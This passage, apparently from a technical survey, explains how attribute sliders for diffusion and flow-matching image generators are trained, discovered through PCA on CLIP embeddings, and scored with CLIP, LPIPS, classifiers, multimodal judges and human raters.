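| | Prompt ladder | 0.204 | 0.363 | 0.56 |
| | Measured Sliders | 0.153 | 0.087 | 1.76 |
| FLUX.1-dev | LoRA trained on prompts | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.72 |
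| | AttributeControl | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.60 |
| | Prompt ladder | 1.122 | 1.534 | 0.73 |
| | FreeSliders | 1.949 | 0.652 | 2.99 |
| | Measured Sliders | 3.070 | 0.915 | 3.36 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, the measured slider was the only method that changed the lighting more than it changed anything else. The lighting moved steadily in the requested direction in 98.9 percent of its slider sequences, but covered only about 15 percent of the natural range.

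On FLUX.1-dev, Chen and colleagues trained two adapters that differed only in the loss, and the measured loss produced 295 times the effect of the text-based loss. Prompts can still specify lighting on this model, since FreeSliders, which also relies on opposed prompts, achieved nearly two-thirds of the measured slider's effect with a similar ratio of effect to drift. The adapter trained with the text-based loss seems to have failed to learn a contrast that the base model could already produce.

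Chen and colleagues also stored five appearance sliders in one file and tested them on six new scenes. The ratio of effect to drift averaged 2.59, against 1.50 for FreeSliders, the strongest alternative. For saturation, however, the ratio was 0.97, lower than for all four other methods, so moving the saturation slider changed some other measurement slightly more than saturation itself. FreeSliders also had a higher ratio for tint, 2.14 against 1.79.

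With two sliders active, both attributes moved in the requested direction in 96.7 percent of images. With three, all the requested attributes did so in 86.1 percent. The additivity error, which is the gap between the combined change and the sum of the separate ones, was 0.065 for pairs and 0.116 for triples. Attributes whose sliders stayed at zero drifted by 0.349 natural ranges with two active sliders, almost as much as the weaker of the two requested changes (0.356). With three active sliders they drifted by 0.406, well above the weakest requested change (0.240).

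A stricter test also set limits on the size of each change, the drift and the loss of visual similarity. Only 45.2 percent of pairs and 15.1 percent of triples passed. An experimenter who varies brightness and warmth together should therefore measure the other attributes in every image, even if the sliders were trained not to change them.

Adapter strengths are not in common units across sliders either. At the same strength, the sliders' effects differed by a factor of 63. Chen and colleagues measured each slider's effect at several strengths, then rescaled the sliders so that a value of 1 produced roughly the same effect for each, measured in natural ranges. This reduced the factor to 2.2 on new scenes. They measured only positive strengths and reused the scale for negative ones, so a value of −1 may not produce the exact opposite of +1.

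### Contrasts between velocities

On a flow-matching model such as FLUX.1-dev, the text contrast is taken between velocities:

target = v̂(person) + η · (v̂(old person) − v̂(young person))

Because a velocity implies the noise ε = zₜ + (1 − t) · v, subtracting one prompt's prediction from another's removes the noisy picture zₜ and leaves

ε̂(old) − ε̂(young) = (1 − t) · (v̂(old) − v̂(young))

The two contrasts therefore point the same way but differ in size. The noise contrast is a tenth of the velocity contrast at t = 0.9, when the picture is mostly noise, and nine-tenths of it at t = 0.1. Unless the designer reweights the steps, training on velocities weights the noisy early steps, where layout forms, more heavily than training on noise does.

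With image pairs, the correct velocity is ε − A for the first picture and ε − B for the second. The noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving A − B, the plain difference between the two pictures. *PairEdit* (2025) puts this difference directly into its training target:

target = β · ε + η · (A − B)

The constant β sets the amount of noise, and η sets the size of the edit. *PairEdit* also trains two adapters. A content adapter learns to reproduce picture A, and a semantic adapter learns to turn A into B while the content adapter is active. The user keeps only the semantic adapter as the slider. When training left out the content adapter, edits also changed an animal's fur color or a person's hairstyle, presumably because a single adapter had to store the example's appearance along with the change.

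*PairEdit* compares text-trained and pair-trained sliders on FLUX.1-dev, with 500 images per attribute. Each cell gives the CLIP similarity to a description of the edit, then the LPIPS distance from the original.

| Attribute | Slider from prompts | Slider from image pairs | PairEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.227 / 0.163 | 0.226 / 0.172 | 0.238 / 0.136 |
| Smile | 0.256 / 0.175 | 0.272 / 0.138 | 0.290 / 0.112 |
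| Chubbiness | 0.233 / 0.142 | 0.233 / 0.175 | 0.242 / 0.082 |
| Glasses | 0.243 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.171 | 0.289 / 0.091 |

Image pairs gave the original method no general advantage for attributes with ordinary names. They helped with smiles, but for the other three attributes the slider trained on pairs changed the picture more than the one trained on prompts and matched the description no better. *PairEdit* was ahead in every row. In a study with 24 people, participants preferred its results to those of the older pair method 96 percent of the time. No official FLUX version of the older method was available, so the researchers adapted the Stable Diffusion XL code themselves, and some of the gap may come from the conversion.

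### A light switch with two adapters

The pair loss places A at the negative end of a slider and B at the positive end, which assumes that changing A into B is the reverse of changing B into A. In *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption failed for turning a lamp on and off. They trained adapters for FLUX.1 Kontext, a flow-matching model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, on about 320 pairs of interiors with a lamp off and on. About 90 percent of the pairs were synthetic and the rest were photographs.

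To isolate the adapter's contribution, they run the model twice on the same noisy input, with strengths +s and −s, and compute

Δ = (v(+s) − v(−s)) / 2s

With s = 1, this is half the difference between the two runs. We can write the velocity at strength a as v₀ + a · D + a² · C, where v₀ is the base model's prediction, D is the part of the adapter's effect that reverses with the sign, and C is a distortion that appears at either sign. Subtracting the two runs removes v₀ and C and leaves 2s · D, so Δ equals D.

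Golenderov and colleagues tried a simpler method, subtracting the prediction made with the adapter off, but the results were worse than those of the unmodified editor. Given an instruction to turn on a lamp, FLUX.1 Kontext may only brighten the lampshade or change its texture, without lighting the wall behind it. Its prediction is then a poor baseline for measuring the effect of light.

Each pair gives a forward task, in which the model receives the dark room and must light it, and a reverse task, in which it receives the lit room and must darken it. The training loss has three parts:

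- At strength +s, the model must predict the correct velocity in the forward task.
- Optionally, at strength −s, it must predict the correct velocity in the reverse task.
- The adapter's directions in the two tasks must be opposite, through the penalty ‖Δ_forward + Δ_reverse‖².

The optional part and the penalty conflict. The optional part trains the adapter to darken the lit room at −s, but if +s lights the dark room, the penalty favors an adapter that darkens the lit room at +s.

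Golenderov and colleagues also tried training one adapter to turn lights on at positive values and off at negative values. Turning lights on worked about as well as before, but turning them off became much worse. They attribute this to information missing from the picture. The model can turn on a lamp by adding light to a room that is already visible, but to turn one off it must reconstruct surfaces washed out by glare, along with the shadows and colors that the lamplight altered. The explanation is plausible, but they report the comparison without figures, and conflicting terms in the loss may also have contributed.

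They therefore trained a separate adapter for turning lights off. Its loss gives extra weight to the area around the lamp and also compares averages over large blocks of the image, so that exposure and soft shadows are correct across the room. In some training steps, the instruction is empty and the target is the unchanged image, which teaches the adapter to leave the lamp in place instead of deleting it.

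GPT-5.5, a multimodal model, scored the results. The adapters averaged 1.92 out of 2 for turning the lamp on and 1.69 for turning it off. They did much worse on physical plausibility, averaging 1.69 and 1.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, though no competing system scored higher. Overall, they only slightly outscored LightLab, the closest competitor, in both tasks (0.608 to 0.591 and 0.531 to 0.518). The averages are consistent with test sets of 13 and 16 images, which would be too few to rank systems this close together. Golenderov and colleagues treat the adapters as switches and leave continuous dimming for future work.

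Other slider work suggests the same asymmetry. *FlowSlider* can reverse an edit with a negative strength, so a slider from neutral to smiling can also make a face more serious. These reverse edits were less stable than the forward ones, particularly when the attribute had no clear opposite. *VIBE* used an age slider only in the aging direction to make its training pairs. An experimenter who runs a slider from −1 to +1 should therefore check each side of zero separately, because a change in the slope of a classifier's score at zero may come from the slider itself.

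### Learning to cancel an edit

A FLUX.1 Kontext user can ask for a laugh but has no reliable way to ask for 40 percent of one. *SliderEdit* (2025), an earlier paper by Zarei and colleagues, adds this control by training an adapter to undo the instruction. For a prompt P that contains several instructions, the loss is

loss = ‖v̂_adapted(P) − v̂(P without instruction i)‖²

The frozen editor supplies the second prediction. Zarei and colleagues used a simpler version for their main experiments, in which the whole prompt counts as one instruction and the frozen editor receives either an empty prompt or "keep the image the same".

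The scale therefore runs backwards compared with other sliders, with no edit at adapter strength 1 and the full edit at 0. A strength of 0.6 should give a partial laugh, and a negative strength exaggerates the laugh. A program can show the user 1 minus the adapter strength, so that the number rises with the edit.

Zarei and colleagues first tried to weaken an instruction by blending the vectors for its words with blank padding vectors. This produced some intermediate edits, but control was limited and the edits changed abruptly. They then applied the adapter only to the vectors for the instruction's words, which lets a user adjust the strength of "make her laugh" and "make her hair curly" separately. A version for single instructions acts on all the text and image vectors.

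One adapter works for every instruction, so a new attribute needs no new training. Zarei and colleagues trained it on between 1,000 and 8,000 editing examples, for 300 to 1,000 iterations on one processor. The examples supply source pictures and instructions, but the loss does not use the finished edits because the editor itself produces the target. The editor's unedited output is a reliable target because returning a picture unchanged is easy. The zero point used by Golenderov and colleagues was less reliable because it depended on the editor's flawed representation of a lit lamp.

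On a set of face photographs, the single-instruction version kept people more recognizable than explicit classifier-free guidance did, with a face-recognition distance of 0.27 against 0.34. Guidance's maximum edit was slightly stronger. Concept Sliders had a distance of 0.71, but its sliders modify generated images, so Zarei and colleagues first had to find a way to regenerate each photograph approximately. Much of that distance may have come from the regeneration.

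The method can't remove side effects that come from the editing model itself. Zarei and colleagues observed that an instruction to change a person's skin tone could also affect hair color or lighting, even without their adapter. Their slider scales the strength of the whole edit, including these side effects.

### What each kind of training leaves open

The methods differ in where the definition of the attribute comes from, and each leaves something for the generator to fill in.

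| Training signal | What it specifies | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed prompts | The base model's contrast between two descriptions | Which visible features make up the attribute, and how much each should change |
| Image pairs | An example of each end | Which difference between the pictures matters, and how to apply it to other subjects |
| A measured quantity | The amount of change in one formula, and no change in the others | What in the scene causes the change, and anything without a formula |
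| The editor's neutral output | The full edit and its absence | What the full edit should contain, and how strength should grow between the ends |

The gap in the last row has prompted further work. *UniSlider* (2026) notes that such methods supervise the adapter strength only at its extremes, if at all. *SliderEdit++*, by Zarei and colleagues, adds training on intermediate strengths.

A measurement can be exact and still not match what people mean by an attribute. The lighting measurement compares the brightness of the two sides of an image, so a lamp on the right raises it, but so does a white cupboard on the right. On Stable Diffusion XL, the images in a lighting sequence had an average DINO similarity of 0.957, which is high enough that the slider probably didn't add furniture. On FLUX.1-dev, the lighting changed more, but the similarity was only 0.792, so the rest of the scene changed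 more too.

Age has no such formula. Photographs of the same people taken forty years apart would make good pairs, but the later ones would also differ in hairstyle, glasses and camera. Editing photographs with an instruction such as "make her older" would build the editor's assumptions about old age into the pairs. A researcher could use an age-estimating network in place of the formula, but the slider might then learn whatever raises the estimate, whether or not the person looks older.

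## Finding sliders without naming the attribute first

Every training method described so far needs someone to specify the attribute in advance, with words, example images or a formula. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster". It finds the main ways in which the generator's images for that prompt differ from one another and trains a slider for each, which is named only afterwards.

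According to Adobe Research (2025), where most of the team worked, they first built sliders for the parts a person would draw, such as a dog's eyes and tail. But the generated dogs varied more by breed, from something like a golden retriever to something like a pit bull, so the team decided to work with the variation the generator already produced.

### From one prompt to 64 sliders

The method has four steps:

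1. Generate about 5,000 images from the prompt, changing only the seed. At each timestep, estimate the finished picture from the noisy one: x̃ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ.
2. Feed these estimates to CLIP, which turns each into a vector φ(x̃).
3. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on the vectors. PCA finds the direction v₁ along which they vary most, then the direction v₂ along which they vary most at right angles to v₁, and so on.
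4. Attach a separate LoRA for each direction and train it to move the CLIP vector that way.

The estimate in step 1 is the noise-mixing formula solved for the picture. It lets training measure a slider's effect without running generation to the end. For slider i, the effect is the shift

Δφᵢ = φ(x̃ with slider i) − φ(x̃ without it)

and the objective is

loss = Σᵢ (1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ))

The cosine is 1 when the shift points along vᵢ and 0 when it is at right angles to it. The cosine doesn't depend on the shift's length, so the loss doesn't determine how much the picture changes at a given adapter strength.

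The right angles between the targets keep two sliders from learning the same thing, but only as far as training succeeds, because no term in the loss compares sliders with each other. A slider that copied a perfectly trained neighbor would have a cosine of 0 with its own target and a loss of 1. But if two sliders both moved halfway between v₁ and v₂, each would have a cosine of 0.71 with its target and a loss of only 0.29, even though the two sliders would be identical.

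When Gandikota and colleagues trained several sliders on one concept without this objective, many were redundant or meaningless. When they kept the objective but applied it to the generator's own output instead of CLIP vectors, the sliders controlled color, texture and shape. Even the full method can produce near-duplicates. *RankT2I* (Allada and Yanardag, 2026) examined the method's first few landscape sliders and found that two seemed to add rows to a field of grass. On FLUX, the sliders it examined mostly changed the color tone.

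Finding and training 64 directions takes under two hours on one A100, a data-center GPU. The conference version of the paper reports about 65 minutes, an eighth of the time that 64 Concept Sliders would need. Allada and Yanardag needed longer, about six and a half hours for 100 directions on a diffusion model and nearly five on FLUX. Cherep and colleagues used 50,000 images per set of 64 sliders, which took about nine hours on a newer GPU.

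### Three experiments on variety

The main experiments use SDXL-DMD, a version of Stable Diffusion XL distilled to need only four denoising steps. Distilled models are fast, but different seeds often give similar pictures, a fault known as mode collapse.

In the concept experiment, Gandikota and colleagues found 32 directions for each concept, such as "monster" or "dog", and generated 2,500 images with three randomly chosen sliders active in each. They measured a 40 percent gain in diversity, using the DreamSim distance between images, and the images matched their prompts about as well as before. People who compared grids of images judged the slider images more diverse than those from plain SDXL-DMD in 72.4 percent of comparisons. That figure fell to 62.5 percent when a language model had expanded SDXL-DMD's prompts, so better prompts can supply some of the same variety.

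For art, they decomposed the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into 64 directions. They compared the resulting images with a reference set covering 4,388 artists whom Stable Diffusion XL can imitate, from a list hobbyists had compiled by hand. The comparison used Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the statistics of their features from a pretrained network, so a lower score means a closer match.

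| Source of the images | FID from the artist images | Comparisons SliderSpace won: more diverse / more useful |
|---|---|---|
| One generic prompt | 76.08 | 87% / 88% |
| 4,388 style names from language models | 38.84 | 73% / 67% |
| 64 Concept Sliders | 32.86 | no comparison |
| SliderSpace, 64 directions | 19.12 | – |
| The artists' real names | reference set | 54% / 63% |

Ten discovered directions were enough to match the 64 Concept Sliders, and the gains shrank after about 40. FID describes whole sets of images, so the low value means only that random combinations of sliders cover a range of styles similar to the artists'. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that individual sliders do not correspond to individual artists.

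In both experiments, the images used to find the directions came from the full Stable Diffusion XL. Some of the added variety may therefore have come from the full model rather than from anything already in the distilled one.

In the last experiment, Gandikota and colleagues tried to undo mode collapse in general. They took 8,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, enriched them with a language model, and trained 64 all-purpose sliders on images generated by SDXL-DMD. Over 30,000 captions, FID was 15.52 for the distilled model and 11.72 for the full one. With random sliders on, the distilled model reached 12.12, closing 89 percent of the gap. Its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, also improved slightly, from 28.92 to 29.13.

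Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, repeated this kind of test on single concepts, using the full model's images as the reference. SliderSpace improved the distilled model's FID for cars, cats, dogs and people (from 86.94 to 41.52 for people), but worsened it for monsters, from 103.95 to 136.89. They also had a vision-language model rate differences between pairs of SliderSpace images on a scale from 1 to 5. The subject's attributes scored 4.67 and the background 1.65, so the extra variety was mostly in the subject.

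All of these tests measure what the sliders do together. A set whose sliders each changed three attributes at once could do just as well, so the tests are weak evidence that a single slider can be used for measurement.

### What a name claims

A researcher who calls a discovered slider "Feminine" is making three separate claims: that a direction exists in CLIP's embedding, that the adapter follows it, and that the word describes what changes.

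PCA almost always returns a direction, whether or not the variation means anything to people. It is more useful to check whether the same direction comes back from a new batch of images. If two components have almost equal variance, a small change in the sample can rotate them into each other, so that a second run finds different sliders.

One can easily check whether the adapter follows its direction by generating images from new seeds, with and without the slider, and computing the cosine between the shift in CLIP space and vᵢ. Cherep and colleagues write that moving one slider changes the image along a single CLIP direction "by construction". That is true of the training targets, but how far it holds for a trained adapter depends on the cosine.

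A slider's name needs a separate check because the training objective contains no words. Gandikota and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a multimodal model, several image pairs for each slider and asked it to identify the change. Some of its labels combine two attributes, such as "Teal Tinted Vintage" for a car. It labeled one slider for "scientist" as "Black Lab Technician", but Gandikota and colleagues could not tell whether the images showed a technician or a scientist.

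Cherep and colleagues used a longer procedure for the face sliders they later used to probe multimodal models. A person first selected 10 of the 64 sliders for their recognizable and useful effects. A language model wrote 261 candidate labels for faces, and an embedding model scored how well each label matched each image. A label's score for a slider was its average match with images from the top quarter of slider values minus its average match with images from the bottom quarter, with negative results set to zero. An algorithm then gave each slider a different label, and another language model refined the choice using the five best candidates and their scores.

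To see how a name can fail while the other two claims hold, take a CLIP space with only two numbers, one for how feminine a face looks and one for earrings. Give both the same spread, and suppose that the generator usually puts earrings on women, so that the correlation is 0.6. PCA returns two directions:

- (0.71, 0.71), with 80 percent of the variance, runs from masculine faces without earrings to feminine faces with them.
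- (0.71, −0.71), with 20 percent, runs from masculine faces with earrings to feminine faces without them.

An adapter could follow either direction perfectly, but neither direction is femininity or earrings alone, so the label "Feminine" would describe half of what the first slider does. PCA generally mixes attributes that occur together because it finds the directions of largest variation rather than the attributes people name.

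Something like this seems to have happened with the real face sliders. The best-scoring label for the fifth slider was "Earrings", followed by "Female Presenting" and "Feminine". For the ninth, it was "Female Presenting", followed by "Feminine" and "Earrings". The refining model, which was told never to give two sliders near-duplicate names, called the fifth slider "Feminine" and the ninth "Earrings". Each name was therefore closer to the other slider's top label than to its own. If a probed model prefers high values of the "Earrings" slider, we can't tell from the name whether it is responding to jewelry or to apparent gender. The "Eyeglasses" slider is also suspect, since its next four labels were all types of facial hair.

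Directions made from labeled data can have the same problem. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a direction made by averaging the representations of faces labeled "bald". Adding it to a picture of a woman could also make the person look male, because most of the bald people in the data were men.

Allada and Yanardag's results suggest that automatic names for slider directions are often poor. They had GPT-5 caption the SliderSpace directions, then used a question-answering model to score whether the images showed what the captions described. The average score was 0.52 on the diffusion model and 0.67 on FLUX, compared with 0.82 and 0.92 for their own method. The comparison favors their method because it starts with words and tends to choose those the generator can render. A weak edit would also lower the score as much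 as a wrong caption. Even so, the results are a reason to test an automatic name before relying on it.

A direct test of the ninth slider would run it on "a portrait of a man" and "a portrait of a woman" and score earrings and apparent gender separately in every image. If earrings appear on both and the faces otherwise stay the same, the name is accurate. The scores should come from people or from a classifier not built on CLIP, since a CLIP-based classifier could miss the same changes that the slider's training missed.

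### What the embedding leaves out

The CLIP embedding limits both which sliders the method can find and which side effects training can discourage. If CLIP assigns the same vector to pictures of a shelf with three cups and with four, the extra cup adds nothing to the variance that PCA divides up, so it can't become the target of a slider. A slider for another attribute can still add a cup as a side effect, because a change that doesn't affect the CLIP vector doesn't affect the loss either.

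Near-misses of this kind exist in real images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search of two large image collections for pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. *un²CLIP* (2025) tests improved versions of CLIP on a benchmark of pairs chosen in the same way, which cover nine kinds of difference, including orientation, count, position and viewpoint. The benchmark's makers chose the pairs to make CLIP fail, so the results show what CLIP can miss but not how often it does.

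CLIP's image vectors also hold more information than its performance at matching images to captions suggests. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), a simple classifier trained on these vectors could detect an object with an unusual pairing of color and shape among up to 35 objects, with over 80 percent accuracy. SliderSpace uses the image vectors, so it will miss less than CLIP's caption-matching failures imply. But PCA ranks directions by variance, so a detail that barely changes the vector may rank below the 64th component and not get a slider.

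Changing the encoder changes which sliders the method finds. Gandikota and colleagues got about the same overall diversity with DINOv2 as with CLIP, though each encoder did better on some concepts. When they used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, the prompt "person" produced sliders for glasses, wrinkles and cheekbones.

Skierś and colleagues find directions without an outside encoder. They take two images from the same prompt and compute how the vector for one word, such as "dog", would have to change to move the generator's prediction from the first image toward the second. After 10,000 such calculations, they split the results into directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each result from a few learned parts. Given equal computing time, the method produced more varied images than SliderSpace for cats, monsters and people, less varied ones for cars, and about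 equally varied ones for dogs. It can't find a change that the word's vector doesn't control.

They argue that CLIP arranges images differently from the generator. As evidence, they moved in even steps between pairs of concepts in Stable Diffusion XL's text embedding, and the resulting images traced a path through CLIP space about six times as long as the straight line between its endpoints. Part of that length may be random scatter, because successive steps had an average cosine of −0.47, close to the −0.5 that scatter alone would give.

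### Compared with opposed prompts

Opposed prompts limit a researcher to attributes they can put into words, but they can ask for an age slider directly. SliderSpace produces a separate age slider only if age lines up with a principal component. The ten face sliders that Cherep and colleagues kept include one named "Child" but none named for old age.

Skierś and colleagues point out that contrasting prompts can't reveal an attribute that nobody thought to name, and few people would have written a prompt pair for the range from retriever to pit bull. Some words also have no effect. For example, Allada and Yanardag found that image editors failed to give a dress a "tulip hem" or a "lower waistline". Discovery avoids these problems because it starts from images the generator has already made, but it can't produce a slider for variation that never appears in those images.

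The portrait experiment is about age, so opposed prompts are the better starting point. Discovered sliders suit a researcher who doesn't yet know which attributes matter. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that such unsupervised methods are hard to use at scale because they depend on manual inspection to give directions a meaning. With 64 sliders, a researcher can still inspect every one, then train a new slider from prompts or image pairs for any attribute worth testing on its own.

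## How sliders are scored

Most slider papers follow Gandikota and colleagues in using the rise in CLIP similarity to measure the size of the edit and LPIPS distance to measure unwanted change. Both measures leave out things that would matter in the portrait experiment.

### CLIP change and LPIPS

Write a(x, c) for the CLIP similarity between picture x and text c, x₀ for the unedited picture and x_η for the picture at slider value η. *FreeSliders* gives the CLIP change for a whole slider as

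ΔCLIP = mean over η ≠ 0 of |a(x_η, c₊) − a(x₀, c₊)|

where c₊ describes the edit, for example "old person". Gandikota and colleagues used a single positive strength in their main comparison, so there the mean has only one term.

Suppose that the CLIP similarity at slider values 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 20, 22, 24 and 26 for one age slider and 20, 26, 26 and 26 for another. Both sliders end at 26, but ΔCLIP is 4 for the first and 6 for the second, because the second already reaches 26 at value 1. ΔCLIP also uses the absolute value of the change, so a fall from 20 to 14 counts as much as a rise from 20 to 26. Finally, CLIP similarity can stay high even when strong guidance degrades the picture, as *FreeSliders* notes.

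LPIPS can detect changes that nobody thought to describe. But wrinkles and grey hair are changes too, so even a perfect age slider has an LPIPS distance above zero, and a stronger edit usually increases it. The distance also doesn't show which attribute moved. Gandikota and colleagues' age tests make this visible, because they also counted how often the person's race or gender changed:

| Method | CLIP rise | LPIPS distance | Race or gender changed |
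|---|---|---|---|
| Full slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Slider without preservation prompts | 3.39 | 0.17 | 36% |
| Slider without the low-rank constraint | 3.18 | 0.23 | 19% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 33% |
| Composition | 3.14 | 0.13 | 38% |

Composition has the second-smallest LPIPS distance but changed race or gender most often, twice as often as the slider without the low-rank constraint, which has the largest distance. Choosing between these two by LPIPS would therefore mean picking composition, the wrong one for the portrait experiment. The rise in CLIP score is no better a guide, since it was only slightly lower without the preservation prompts.

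### Range, smoothness and preservation

*FreeSliders* proposes that a good slider has three properties. Range is how far the attribute can move, for example from age 20 to 100 rather than only to 70. Smoothness is whether the ages in between appear at even intervals. Preservation is whether the rest of the picture stays the same.

Conceptual range compares the two ends of the slider:

CR = ½ · [a(x_max, c₊) − a(x_min, c₊)] + ½ · [a(x_min, c₋) − a(x_max, c₋)]

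Here x_min and x_max are the pictures at the lowest and highest slider values, and c₋ describes the opposite attribute, such as "young person". The first bracket of the paper's formula has a misprint that subtracts a term from itself, so in the version above it mirrors the second bracket.

Conceptual smoothness uses the gaps between neighbouring pictures:

CSM = standard deviation of the gaps gᵢ = Aᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ

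The values A are similarities to c₊ for positive slider values and to c₋ for negative ones, rescaled so that the highest attainable similarity is 1. The gaps on each side of zero are computed separately. A lower CSM is better.

Semantic preservation is the familiar LPIPS distance, averaged over the sequence:

SP = mean over η ≠ 0 of LPIPS(x_η, x₀)

To show why ΔCLIP needed replacing, *FreeSliders* compares pairs of slider sequences for age, glasses and a cluttered room. In each pair, the slider with the higher ΔCLIP looks worse. Some of these sliders barely change the picture over part of their range, and others change it abruptly. In another example, the picture jumps at the beginning and then stays constant. The researchers relied on their own judgment of which sliders looked better and did not test it with raters. The examples show that ΔCLIP can mislead, but they don't show how often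 it does or whether people would generally agree with the new measures.

The range formula does account for the direction of change. At the default slider values, the smile slider made with Prompt Sliders had a range of −4.70, so its pictures moved away from a smile as the value rose. That movement would have raised the slider's ΔCLIP score. But range depends only on the two ends of the slider, so a slider that changes the picture only at negative values can have the same range as one that changes it equally in both directions.

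Smoothness is harder to trust. Read literally, the definition leaves out the unedited picture, so the slider with similarities of 20, 26, 26 and 26 has gaps of 0 and 0 and scores as perfectly smooth. Including the unedited picture makes the gaps 6, 0 and 0, which reveals the jump. A slider that does nothing should also get a perfect 0, but the benchmark lists 0.30 for a Prompt-to-Prompt age slider whose range and LPIPS distance were both 0.00, so the published numbers presumably involve further rescaling. The scores also differ little between methods, with averages on images from 0.257 to 0.292. Prompt-to-Prompt has the best average, though its range is only about a fifth of the trained slider's. Later benchmarks, including SlideBench and the one in *UniSlider*, also score evenness.

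*FreeSliders* combines the three measures into an overall score, CR / (1 + SP) + (1 − CSM). Adding 1 to SP keeps the fraction from becoming very large when the LPIPS distance is tiny, but it also gives preservation very little weight. The trained slider scored 3.11. Cutting its LPIPS distance by more than two-thirds, to match the training-free method, would have added about 0.10, while increasing its range by only 12 percent, also to match that method, would have added about 0.29. The three measures are more useful separately when a slider is used for measurement.

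### Embeddings, classifiers, multimodal judges and people

Range and smoothness are calculated differently, but both still depend on CLIP's estimate of how old a face looks. An embedding such as CLIP's takes little compute and works for any attribute with a name, but it tends to miss or confuse differences that the encoder represents poorly. In *SelfEval*, Rambhatla and Misra (2023) gave CLIP pictures with several candidate captions and counted how often it matched the right one. It scored 85 percent on color and 91 percent on shape, but 55 percent on which object has which attribute, where guessing gives 50, and 41 percent on spatial relations, where guessing gives 25. CLIP is therefore reasonable for scoring a hair-color slider but poor for scoring one that moves a lamp to the left of a chair. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) describes a center bias in the CLIP family, which might make the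 score less sensitive to an object at the edge of the room.

A narrower test uses an attribute classifier. Zhu and colleagues scored their sliders for people with DeepFace, an open-source classifier of facial attributes. They moved one slider at a time and checked whether pictures at higher values got higher scores for that attribute. This checks the order of the pictures but not how much the attribute changes between them. A classifier can also respond to something that only accompanies its label. If an age classifier relies heavily on grey hair, an age slider that only turns hair grey will appear to work. A classifier also covers only the labels it was trained on. For sliders unrelated to people, Zhu and colleagues used comparisons by human raters.

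When the attribute is a physical quantity, a formula can replace the classifier, as in Chen and colleagues' lighting measurement. They call a slider sequence monotone if the rank correlation between slider value and measurement exceeds 0.8. Such a sequence can still contain a reversal, because swapping two neighbours in a correctly ordered sequence of five pictures only lowers the correlation to 0.9.

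Multimodal models can judge almost any edit from a written question, but their judgments depend on how the edit is presented. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) tested five such judges on 1,196 edited images, adding cues that left the quality of the edit unchanged. Swapping the order of two candidates reversed up to 60.9 percent of decisions, whereas repeating the same question reversed between 1.0 and 10.5 percent. An invented majority opinion raised the ratings of all five judges. Some judges' ratings also varied without any cue. When GPT-5.5, the model that scored the lamp adapters described earlier, rated the same edit twice, its ratings differed by about one point out of ten. Variation of that size could easily hide the difference between neighbouring pictures in a slider sequence.

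These judges can also miss off-target changes. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on choosing the true difference between two images from four options, one of which was "no difference". On changes in texture, noise, lighting and overall color, three small open models were right 8.7 to 33.3 percent of the time, and mostly answered that nothing had changed. Size alone did not solve the problem, since Grok 4.3 scored 40.7 percent, against 88.8 percent for Kimi K2.5. Every pair contained a real difference, so the test does not measure false alarms. Grok scored 15.3 percent on texture, which makes it a bad choice for checking whether an age slider has also smoothed the skin.

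Human raters are the natural standard for how a picture looks, although they are inconsistent and open to suggestion. *ScoreDial* (2026) describes a method for generating images with a requested level of an attribute. In its rating studies, 15 people scored 40 images of tires for slip resistance or 40 images of soap for translucency, without knowing the requested level. The average ratings had a rank correlation with that level of 0.827 for tires and 0.860 for soap. Each rater also scored eight hidden repeats as a consistency check, but the exclusion rule was lenient. A rater's two scores for the same image could differ by two points on average, even on the five-point tire scale. In a separate comparison with other methods, raters were told beforehand that the attribute was supposed to increase from left to right in each row of images, which may have helped them see an increase.

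Human raters can still reveal errors in an automatic score. Gandikota and colleagues trained a "repair" slider to make pictures more realistic, and raters preferred its output in 80 percent of pairs. But FID, which measures how closely two sets of images match, improved when the slider moved the other way, toward distortion. Raters also found distorted hands in 62 percent of ordinary Stable Diffusion XL pictures and 22 percent of those made with a slider for fixing hands. These studies tested realism, not whether people would judge the steps of the age slider to be even.

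### When one encoder does three jobs

An evaluator's errors distort scores more when the slider or the generator shares them. Rambhatla and Misra compared two diffusion models that encode prompts with different versions of CLIP. On all three sets of prompts, each model ranked above the other when the scorer was the version of CLIP it had been built with. They suggest that the images retain traces of the text encoder, which the matching scorer detects. Two models are a small sample, but the reversal shows that a ranking can depend on the choice of scorer. Sliders trained from opposed prompts are also at risk of this bias, since Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP.

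The overlap can go further. Suppose a researcher uses SliderSpace to find a slider that makes faces look friendlier, and raising it also turns the head from left to right. CLIP might give almost the same vector to both orientations, since it often misses differences in orientation in the benchmark that *un²CLIP* uses.

- In training, the loss compares CLIP vectors, so turning the head costs almost nothing.
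- In scoring, ΔCLIP, range and smoothness use those same vectors and come out the same with or without the turn.
- In the experiment, a probed model with a CLIP image encoder receives nearly the same input for both orientations, so its ratings give no sign of the turn either.

The turned head may not affect that model's ratings, because the model can't detect it. But people shown the same pictures notice where a face is looking. If their ratings differ from the model's, the researcher may conclude that people and the model weight friendliness differently, when people were partly responding to the turned head.

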